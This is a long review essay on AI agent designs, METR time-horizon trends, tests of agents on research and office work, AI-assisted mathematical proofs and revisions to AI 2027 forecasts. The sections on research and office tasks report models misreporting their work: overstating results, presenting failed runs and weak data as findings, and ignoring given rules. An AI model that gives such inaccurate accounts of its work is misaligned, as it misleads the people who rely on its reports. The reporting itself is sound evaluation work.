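LeCun wants agents to have a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its present state and an action. An agent can use this model to predict the results of several plans and choose the best one. The design he published in 2022 has separate modules for perception, the world model, short-term memory and choosing actions. A cost module scores how bad each predicted state would be, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task. The designers write the basic costs, so the agent chooses subgoals but not its ultimate goals.

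The world model would use a method that LeCun calls a joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network turns the present scene into a vector, another does the same for a later scene, and a third learns to predict the second vector from the first. The system does not predict every pixel, so in a video of a tree in the wind, it can ignore the exact position of each leaf and still represent the tree. Designers have to prevent the networks from giving every scene the same vector, which would make the predictions perfect but useless.

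Meta tested the idea in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, which trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. This is good evidence that a world model can reduce the amount of robot data needed, but not that office work or AI research needs one. A coding agent can run a program and read the error message, so it has less need to predict the result. World models matter more where actions are slow, expensive or irreversible.

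### *Critique of Agent Model* and goals from inside

Eric Xing, Mingkai Deng and Jinyu Hou brought several of these arguments together in *Critique of Agent Model* (June 2026). They call today's coding agents and AI co-scientists "agentic" and reserve "agentive" for systems that meet their stricter standard. They propose the Goal-Identity-Configurator (GIC) architecture as an alternative. The middle column below describes a typical coding agent, and the last column describes their proposal.

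| Dimension | Typical coding agent | GIC architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The user writes the task | The agent divides its goals into levels of subgoals |
| Identity | A prompt describes its role | Its identity changes with experience |
| Decision-making | The model writes the next command | The agent simulates actions in a separately trained world model |
| Self-regulation | The scaffold sets limits and retries failures | A learned configurator does this |
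| Learning | The developer trains a new version | The agent learns from real and simulated experience |

Downes (2026), a writer on learning and technology, quotes the paper's requirement that learning be "continuous and endogenous". The agent would update its own weights from its work. It would also train on situations it makes up with its world model, somewhat as a person rehearses a difficult conversation.

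The invoice agent does not meet this standard even if it never makes a mistake, because its manager chose the goal, its scaffold determines when it searches the records, and its developer decides when to retrain it. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) instead judges agency by behaviour: how consistent a system's preferences are, how far it can proceed without supervision, and whether it keeps pursuing a goal when its first approach fails. A model with a good scaffold could score highly on all three.

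Deng's note on the paper puts the practical claim more strongly, saying that better agents come from models that can "harness themselves" rather than from better harnesses (scaffolds). The results of *Continual Learning Exam* count against this, at least for current models. The same six models had an average completion rate of 28.2% in one harness and 16.8% in another. Reinforcement learning could also move some of these functions inside the model without new modules. A model that has learned to set subgoals and decide when to check its notes already does part of what the paper calls for.

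### The Goodhart objection

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues against a sudden takeoff on the grounds that AI systems need experience to improve. He accepts that companies may automate AI research. But he thinks AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that for most work a company has neither the practice material nor a reliable way to measure success. By Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Reed expects an AI that improves itself inside a data centre to keep getting better at tests while its real abilities fall behind.

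Coding has been unusually easy for models to practise because the internet contains examples of the work, while for most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed compares training on these to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Companies build practice environments to make up for the missing examples, but this is slow. At Mechanize, which sells them, one engineer spends about a week on an environment that fixes a single weakness in a model.

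Reed argues that better sample efficiency can't help where there are no samples. Simulation can't supply them either, because it would have to include the preferences of customers, voters and rivals, some of which nobody can know until those people choose. Even in coding, the measures are imperfect. He notes that on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

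This can make progress look faster than it is. Suppose a model's score on such a test rises from 40% to 80%, and maintainers would accept half of the original solutions but only a quarter of the additional ones. The score doubles, while the share of tasks with a useful solution rises only from 20% to 30%.

This is a strong argument against an isolated data centre producing an AI that could be good at everything. It is weaker against *AI 2027*, where the company sells its agents and pays people to record their work. The first ability that matters in that scenario is AI research, where many of the measurements come from the work itself, since an experiment can show whether a new method trains a better model.

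The most natural reply to Reed is that automated researchers could invent an excellent learning method, and the AI could then learn everything else after its release. Reed doubts that they could recognise a good method without testing it on varied real problems, like those that shaped human evolution. But people learned calculus even though it played no part in their evolution. A company could test a new method on games, languages and software kept out of training. That would show whether the AI learns quickly, though perhaps not whether it would learn to negotiate. Reed concedes that reinforcement learning may generalise better than he thinks, but says he would have expected the companies to show this by now.

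### What still counts as the current architecture

The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* counts memory as part of an agent's scaffold. By that definition, notes, search and saved skills already belong to the current architecture. Periodic retraining does too, because it uses the same network and training methods as the original model.

Test-time training that keeps its changes is harder to classify, since it removes the fixed weights that Patel complained about. It still seems fair to call it an addition if developers can build it into an existing transformer and keep what the model learned in pretraining. LeCun's design and the GIC architecture are more than additions, because a separate world model does the planning and a language model would be at most one component.

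If a language model with a good memory and frequent retraining held down an office job for a year, that would show that Patel was right about what models lacked in 2025 and that Sutton and LeCun were wrong to think such a worker needed a different foundation.

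## 2026: how far language model agents got on long and open-ended work

The tasks researchers gave agents in 2026 were much shorter than a year of office work, but longer and messier than most in 2025. Agents did best on tasks where a program could check the answer. In November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, unsolved since 1859, was found with AI. That same month, none of six leading models met the standard that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, expects of its own employees.

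### Longer tasks with checkable answers

By early 2026, METR's tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long those would take a person instead of timing someone. In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

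METR then added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, nearly twice as fast as METR's original seven-month trend. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the coding and optimisation tasks.

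A work-year of 2,000 hours is 74 times as long as 27 hours. Growing from 27 hours to a work-year takes log<sub>2</sub>(74), or about 6.2, doublings, which is about 22 months at 3.6 months per doubling. The table also shows two slower rates.

| Doubling time | One month of work (167 hours) | One year of work (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | September 2027 | Autumn 2028 |
| 4.2 months | October 2027 | Early 2029 |
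| 7 months | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |

The middle row uses only the two endpoints. Going from one hour to 27 hours takes about 4.75 doublings, and the measurements are 20 months apart, which gives 4.2 months per doubling. A fitted trend can give a different doubling time, especially when the tasks have changed between measurements.

Errors in the human task times affect the estimated doubling time less than they affect the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that no person completed, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, or about four months of progress at the current pace. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had used more skilled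 people on harder tasks. If so, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the true growth would be faster than estimated.

The bigger uncertainty is what an agent with a 2,000-hour horizon could do, since it would fail at half of the tasks of that length. If 50% horizons are still four to six times as long as 80% horizons, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours has an 80% horizon of roughly five to seven hours. Even at the fastest rate in the table, its successors would not reach an 80% horizon of 2,000 hours, or one work-year, until mid-2029.

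The failures also cluster on particular tasks. METR looked at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the agent again would therefore not fix many of the failures, and an employer would need to know in advance which tasks the agent always fails.

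Few jobs include a year-long task with clear instructions and an automatic score. METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests score it.

Data from inside AI companies suggest that horizons on real work are much shorter than benchmarks imply. Naam compared figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from a benchmark index. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may depend on whose working time is used to measure task length. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's staff. If OpenAI measured tasks by how long its own staff would take, a similar difference would reduce the factor of 33 to about two to seven.

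If the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would only delay the trend by about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. But Naam found that from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation. If that continues, the dates in the table will be a poor guide to real research work. Four months is a short period, though, and staff may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve.

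### Research without an automatic score

METR's new tasks also tested judgment. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, but from a lower level. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to assess. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reported that the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

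That second result matters for *AI 2027*, whose method for training Agent-3 relies on models to judge work that no program can check.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could carry out a whole research project. They used the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so an agent could not look up the answers. One paper was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data. The researchers who had spent months on each question could grade the agent's work in detail. Kapoor and another member of the team, Arvind Narayanan, had written *AI as Normal Technology*, so they had a public position on the outcome.

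The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in an open scaffold called OpenClaw. For each question it had six days, $3,000 for model calls, further credit for AI chips, its own computer and full web access. It did all the engineering without human help and wrote a paper. The original authors then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
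| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Both scores meant a clear rejection. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions much like those of the human authors. But they tested the ideas on small datasets that they made up or picked by hand. They got negative results and presented these as findings, although the data were too limited to support them.

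The agents were much better at noticing mistakes than at changing approach, both of which Lifland had described as parts of self-correction. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later found. No review of the agents' own work recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and continuing with the same approach. Both had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed direction in the remaining five and a half days.

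Both agents also managed the project poorly. They stopped with hours left and more than half of the model budget unspent, although they could see how much remained and their instructions encouraged them to use it. More time would therefore probably not have helped. They also ignored rules about how long to explore and how long the paper could be.

The study did not compare the agents with researchers working under the same six-day deadline. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Two papers are a small sample. To check whether the scaffold caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex scaffold and saw nearly all of them again. Stronger models have come out since.

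The usual alternative is to submit AI-written papers to a conference without telling the reviewers. AI systems have had papers accepted this way, including one at a workshop in 2025. But NeurIPS twice gave the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submits ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted, and it doesn't have to mention the rejections.

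In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Epoch AI (2026) gave models the narrower task of inventing a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. If the human method had raised a test score from 50 to 60, the models' methods would have raised it to 51.5 and 50.2. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, so their results are weaker evidence about whether models can invent such methods.

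This test had an automatic score, so the lack of one can't explain the failure. Agents had already beaten experts at tuning the training of small models, where each experiment is quick and there are many small improvements to find. Inventing a method requires a better idea, and testing each idea takes far more resources. Kokotajlo expected practice on long tasks to teach models which intermediate steps are worth pursuing. By autumn 2026, such practice had not taught the tested models to do this well in AI research.

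Agents can still speed up research that people direct. Newsroom America reported METR's view that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Office and freelance work

Epoch AI also tried to automate its own work. Its staff collected tasks they do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded AI on the requirements they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best of the six models, meeting 65% of the requirements on average.

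The models missed a third of the requirements, so Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about those models. Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required inferring a pattern from examples.

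The average leaves out some progress because the staff removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. The staff now partly automate that work. If the task had counted equally with the five remaining categories, a perfect score on it would have raised the average from 65% to about 71%.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six newer or updated models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score rose 17 points in about a month, while OpenAI's did not rise. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts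 and struggled to pick out the key findings.

The models also rated their own output above better human work. An agent with this bias is unlikely to revise its work, and a company that used such a model to grade training examples would reinforce the model's weaknesses. Epoch's tasks all come from one organisation, and its staff wrote the grading standard, so the percentages may not apply to other workplaces. But the staff had a practical reason to grade honestly, since they could delegate any task that a model did well enough.

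The Remote Labor Index covers a broader sample of work, using real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with the work of a paid professional and decide whether a client would accept it. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The benchmark has 240 projects, so the best score rose from 6 projects to about 38, partly because of better scaffolds.

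In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed this index and two similar benchmarks. They argued that even high scores would not mean that AI could do a whole profession, because the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. Low scores are more informative for the same reason. Freelance projects don't require most of what an employee has to learn about a company, yet the best agent still failed on 84% of them.

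Companies have also begun to test agents on everyday business tasks. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* gives an agent a small simulated company, with customer records, emails and spreadsheets, and a request that an operations employee might receive. It has more than 600 tasks in six areas of business. A program scores only the data the agent leaves behind, not its reply, so an agent gets no credit for claiming success. In human resources, the leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 43%, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 39%. Each task is a single request, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent could run a business for months, when its earlier mistakes would affect its later work.

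### Unfamiliar games and easy questions

Agents made faster progress on small, unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of short games without instructions, where the player must work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives the model's score as 99.9%. In *AI 2027*, Agent-1 still fails at video games it has not played before. The result is also close to one item on Ruthenis's list, a model that plays games like Pokémon well without any training on them, though a Pokémon game takes much longer to finish.

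MindStudio, a company that sells AI tools, said that OpenAI had connected the model through an adapter that kept its reasoning from one step to the next. OpenAI's chart compared the result with those of older models run under less favourable conditions. Keeping the reasoning is a fair way to test a product that normally does so, but the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the new model and how much from the retained reasoning. The ARC Prize team, which created the benchmark, called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but not proof of general intelligence.

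The games are a good test of exploration, which is one part of general agency, but a weak test of persistence. Their designers also built in a goal for the player to discover, whereas an employee deciding what a customer needs has no guarantee that a correct answer exists.

Models that master such games still make mistakes on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 of these questions, built from ones that some model had already answered wrongly. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when models had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of the question.

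Independent errors can explain a drop of this size, since a model that is right 97% of the time would answer correctly five times in a row 86% of the time. The lower figure is often the relevant one for an agent, because it has to read a screen or a document many times during a job. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. But their questions overstate how often models fail at easy things in general, because each question started from a known failure.

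Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped far less with these errors than with text, which makes sense if the model misreads the image before it starts to reason. Computer work also depends heavily on reading the screen. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests such work, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 72.6% of the time at about 40 minutes per task, up from 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

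### Famous problems in mathematics

In mathematics, by contrast, the best-known result that AI has contributed to is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. The hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread.

On December 4, OpenAI published six papers in which an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture (GeekRadar, 2026, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*). The papers construct "exotic" spheres, spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. OpenAI also proved the main result in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

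Another result contradicted an assumption behind much of computer science. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Simple methods take about n<sup>2</sup> steps for n numbers, and experts had assumed that no method could lower the exponent. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered it to 1.9992. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. For a list of a trillion numbers, the smaller exponent saves only about 2% of the steps, so the result's value is theoretical.

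These results refute Ruthenis's claim that a language model can solve only problems whose solutions, or close neighbours of them, appear in its training data. No solution to the Riemann hypothesis existed for a model to copy. For 3SUM, the training data would have suggested that a faster method was unlikely, because most researchers considered it so. Any proof that combines known ideas could still be called a neighbour of earlier mathematics, but that would include most human mathematics.

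Ruthenis had listed good results on the Millennium Prize Problems among the things that would change his mind. A result on one of the six problems that remained open does not cover the whole list, but it is much more than the useful tools he expected.

The proofs also count against Lunt's claim that models had hardly improved at deep thinking, which for Lunt included scientific insight. Lunt had described deep thinking as a search, so the proofs count even if a model found them by searching through enormous numbers of shallow steps. A forecaster cares mainly about whether the search finds anything new. The proofs are also evidence against LeCun's argument about compounding errors. One false step can ruin a long proof, so the models must have avoided such errors or found and repaired them.

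Patel doubted that automated researchers could solve a problem people had worked on for most of a century. That doubt also becomes weaker, since people had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for much longer. Patel's problem, how to make AI learn as people do, may still be harder for AI because each idea requires costly experiments.

Results in mathematics do not settle whether agents can choose their own goals or learn on the job, because people had stated the mathematical problems precisely long before any model attempted them. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can now solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real aim, understanding.

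Repeated attempts are much more useful when there is a reliable way to check the results. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. In 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or over 99%, and Lean can identify the correct proof. Now suppose the model writes business plans, 1% of which are good, and the only judge approves every good plan but also 2% of the bad ones. Out of 500 plans, the judge would approve about five good ones and ten bad ones. A manager who picked one of these at random would have about a one in three chance of getting a good plan, and would find out whether it was good only after acting on it.

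A model can also discard 499 failed proofs without doing any harm, but the invoice agent can't send a supplier 499 wrong letters before sending the right one. A theorem stays the same while the model works on it, whereas a supplier's contract, a manager's wishes and a competitor's prices change. A theorem's statement also contains everything relevant, but in the Kirgis and Epoch tests, agents had to decide for themselves what counted as good work, and they often decided badly.

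A published proof also doesn't show how many other problems a company tried without success. And a model that is strong in mathematics may not be equally strong in neighbouring fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee broke down Epoch's index by subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

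The time horizon does not capture this unevenness. Nobody had finished a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so its length on METR's scale is unknown, though surely far more than 27 hours. In 2026, a forecast of AI's mathematical results based on its software horizon would have been much too low, and a forecast of its office work based on its mathematics would have been much too high.

### Whether the models are still transformers

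These results support today's architecture only if the models use it, and companies publish little about how their models are designed. OpenAI credits GPT-6 Astra to years of research and large investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers that had early access to the model, called it "lightly looped", which is the clearest public hint about its design.

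A looped transformer, the design that Merrill and Sabharwal studied in 2025, passes its vectors through the same block of layers more than once before producing a token. Suppose a network has 96 layers and runs layers 33 to 64 three times. Each token then passes through 160 layers, but the network stores weights for only 96. A result computed at layer 60 on the first pass is available to layer 33 on the second.

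Looping differs from the neuralese in *AI 2027*, where the vector from one token feeds into the early layers for the next. A looped model can still process all the tokens in a training text at once on each pass, which avoids the main reason neuralese is slow to train. Looping lets the model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, but if the loop is as light as the newsletter suggests, the model must still write out most of a long argument in text that people can read.

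If the description is right, GPT-6 Astra is better evidence that today's design needs additions than that scaling alone is enough. The model still reads and writes tokens, and its extra passes reuse ordinary layers. But Lunt had complained that a transformer has too few layers and can't return to an earlier one, and looping addresses both complaints. Lunt could therefore say that OpenAI had made the kind of architectural change the argument called for.

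The mathematical results are even harder to attribute to a particular design, because the models behind the proofs about 3SUM and four-dimensional spheres are internal and their architectures are not public. These proofs refute the claim that AI systems built by today's companies cannot find deep new ideas, but they cannot show that a plain transformer of 2025 would have found the same ideas with only more computing power.

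## February to November 2026: predictions scored and dates revised

*AI 2027* gave dates and figures for many of its events. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule, but the quantitative measures had moved at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. By July, further data had raised that estimate to about 75%.

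### How fast events followed *AI 2027*

The group gave each measure a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as in the scenario. For example, *AI 2027* puts the first $500 billion company valuation in June 2025, about two months after the scenario's release. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, about six months after the release, so by a simple calculation the pace was a third.

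| Measure | Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June | $500 billion in October |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| 80% time horizon | Central path of the April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace |
| AI's speedup of AI research | Rising through the year | At the end of the year, about where the story began |

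SWE-bench scores started at 72% and rose only 2.5 points by mid-2025, far short of the 13 points the scenario predicted. Other forecasters also overestimated progress. Respondents to a survey cited by the group predicted 88% by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%.

Progress on time horizons was slightly ahead of schedule compared with a central run of the April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as predicted by the team's widely shared graph, which did not come from that model.

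The overall figure also depends on how the group combined the predictions. Averaging by category gave 58% to 66%. Pooling the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though the group considered this method a worse guide. In August, after dropping some old predictions and adding new data, the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70% to 90%.

The group estimated new dates by lengthening the scenario's timeline to match the slower pace. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and its takeoff lasts through 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, 21 months become 32 and 33 become 51, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from August 2027 to December 2028. The group also expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved the 65% estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

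### What the average hides

The stretched calendar delays every part of the scenario by the same proportion. But the takeoff depends mainly on how much AI speeds up AI research, and that measure was the furthest behind. One calculation from the group's own estimates put the speedup at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted by then.

An average can hide a gap like that. Suppose four measures have paces of 110%, 100%, 33% and 17%. They average 65%, but if the takeoff depends on the last one, a forecaster who uses the average will expect it far too soon. Revenue and data centres can grow on schedule for years without AI doing any research.

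Part of the shortfall arose because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so even a speedup that grew as fast as predicted would have been below the forecast level. The 17% is therefore a poor measure of the rate of change, but the objection still stands because the scenario depends on the speedup reaching a certain level by a certain date.

A clearer failure among the predictions for mid-2026 was that China would merge its companies' AI research into one national effort. The AI Futures Project saw no sign of this in August. It also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not secure enough to stop criminal hacking groups and disgruntled employees, as OpenBrain is in the story. Its largest quantitative error was on public attention to AI, which showed no increase in the survey it had chosen as a measure. The gap between Chinese and American models was about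 seven months, close to the predicted six.

### Scoring the rival forecasts

The same method does not work for the rival forecasts to *AI 2027*, because they contain few dated figures. It cannot, for example, show what percentage of its predicted pace *A Bear Case* is running at. The rival forecasts' claims can still be sorted into those that can already be checked against evidence and those that are not yet due.

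| Forecaster and claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ruthenis: models solve only problems close to their training data | Wrong, after the mathematical proofs of 2026 |
| Ruthenis: agents do well on checkable tasks and badly on others | Mostly right so far |
| Ruthenis: the missing breakthrough takes 5 to 15 years | Not due until 2030 to 2040 |
| Lunt: models have hardly improved at deep thinking | Wrong, at least in mathematics |
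| Lunt: predictions for the end of 2027 | Not yet due |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: 2027 will look much like 2025 | Not yet due |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: AI will not clearly beat trained people at forecasting or persuasion | No date given |
| Narayanan and Kapoor: AI takes decades to transform the economy | Not yet due |

Ruthenis has the most mixed record. His explanation of what language models can't do has failed in mathematics, which he had named as an exception that might upset his other predictions. But his view that models are tools that still need people to direct them fits how agents performed on research and office work in 2026.

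The evidence so far has counted least against Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions, partly because their theory allows for rapid progress in capabilities. Spending on AI is some evidence against the slow adoption they predict. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release. But programmers adopt software tools faster than most people, and revenue doesn't show whether organisations have changed how they work.

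In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored a wider group of forecasters in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Over 18 months, superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other questions) and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

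*AI 2027* therefore made the less common mistake of predicting too much progress. Todd's comparison covers a single period of fast growth, which favours forecasters who were optimistic at the start. It also provides more evidence about revenue and test scores than about the automation of research.

### April and August: shorter timelines

The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts three times in 2026. The forecasts cover three milestones: the Automated Coder, which can replace a company's software engineers; the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which can replace its researchers; and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. Dates in the table are medians unless the cell gives a probability.

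| Milestone and forecaster | December 2025 to January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | |
| Automated Coder, Lifland | Early to mid-2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | |
| Automated Coder, Halstead | | | January 2029 | |
| SAR, Kokotajlo | | | 50% before 2029 | Likely in 2027 |
| SAR, Lifland and Halstead | | | | Likely in 2027 |
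| TED-AI, Kokotajlo | December 2030 | About mid-2029 | | 35–65% before 2028 (range for the group) |

The November update concentrated on the two later milestones. Kokotajlo's forecast for the SAR moved forward by at least a year, to 2027. His November 2027 forecast was for the Automated Coder, an earlier milestone, so the matching years don't mean his forecast was unchanged.

The April revision was mainly due to METR's time horizon data. New models had continued the fast trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. On a plain exponential with a four-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months (log<sub>2</sub>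 3 is about 1.6 doublings).

By August, the group wanted to rely less on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added forecasts that extend trends in company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the simple version of the uplift forecast assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially.

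Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Growing uplift minus 1 from 1 to 19 takes log<sub>2</sub>(19), or 4.25, doublings, which is about 21 months and gives a date of May 2028. The full model, which also includes AI speeding up its own development, gives an earlier date.

The simple method's forecast depends heavily on the starting value, giving May 2029 for a current uplift of 1.2 and autumn 2027 for an uplift of 4. METR had measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though it thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey had given an average of 4.

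The doubling time came partly from the same kind of survey. Anthropic's staff had reported an uplift of 1.25 with one model and 4 with another about seven months later. But the figures came from different surveys, and the first was a median for 30 heavy users of Claude Code while the second was a geometric mean, so the growth between them is uncertain. In METR (2026), a May survey of AI users, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, which would move Kokotajlo's simple forecast to early 2029.

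Kokotajlo was struck by how closely the methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue agreed. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledged this and warned of possible subconscious bias. The other forecasters remained less certain. Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, partly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and data shortages.

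Starting with the August update, all the forecasts were also based on the assumption that AI development would go as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, some had been estimates of when a milestone would actually arrive, while others had assumed that nobody would slow AI down. A reader who expects governments or companies to intervene would therefore expect later dates than these.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace

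The largest revision followed a METR report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees worked on the study between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free model use.

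METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. The public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, that index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

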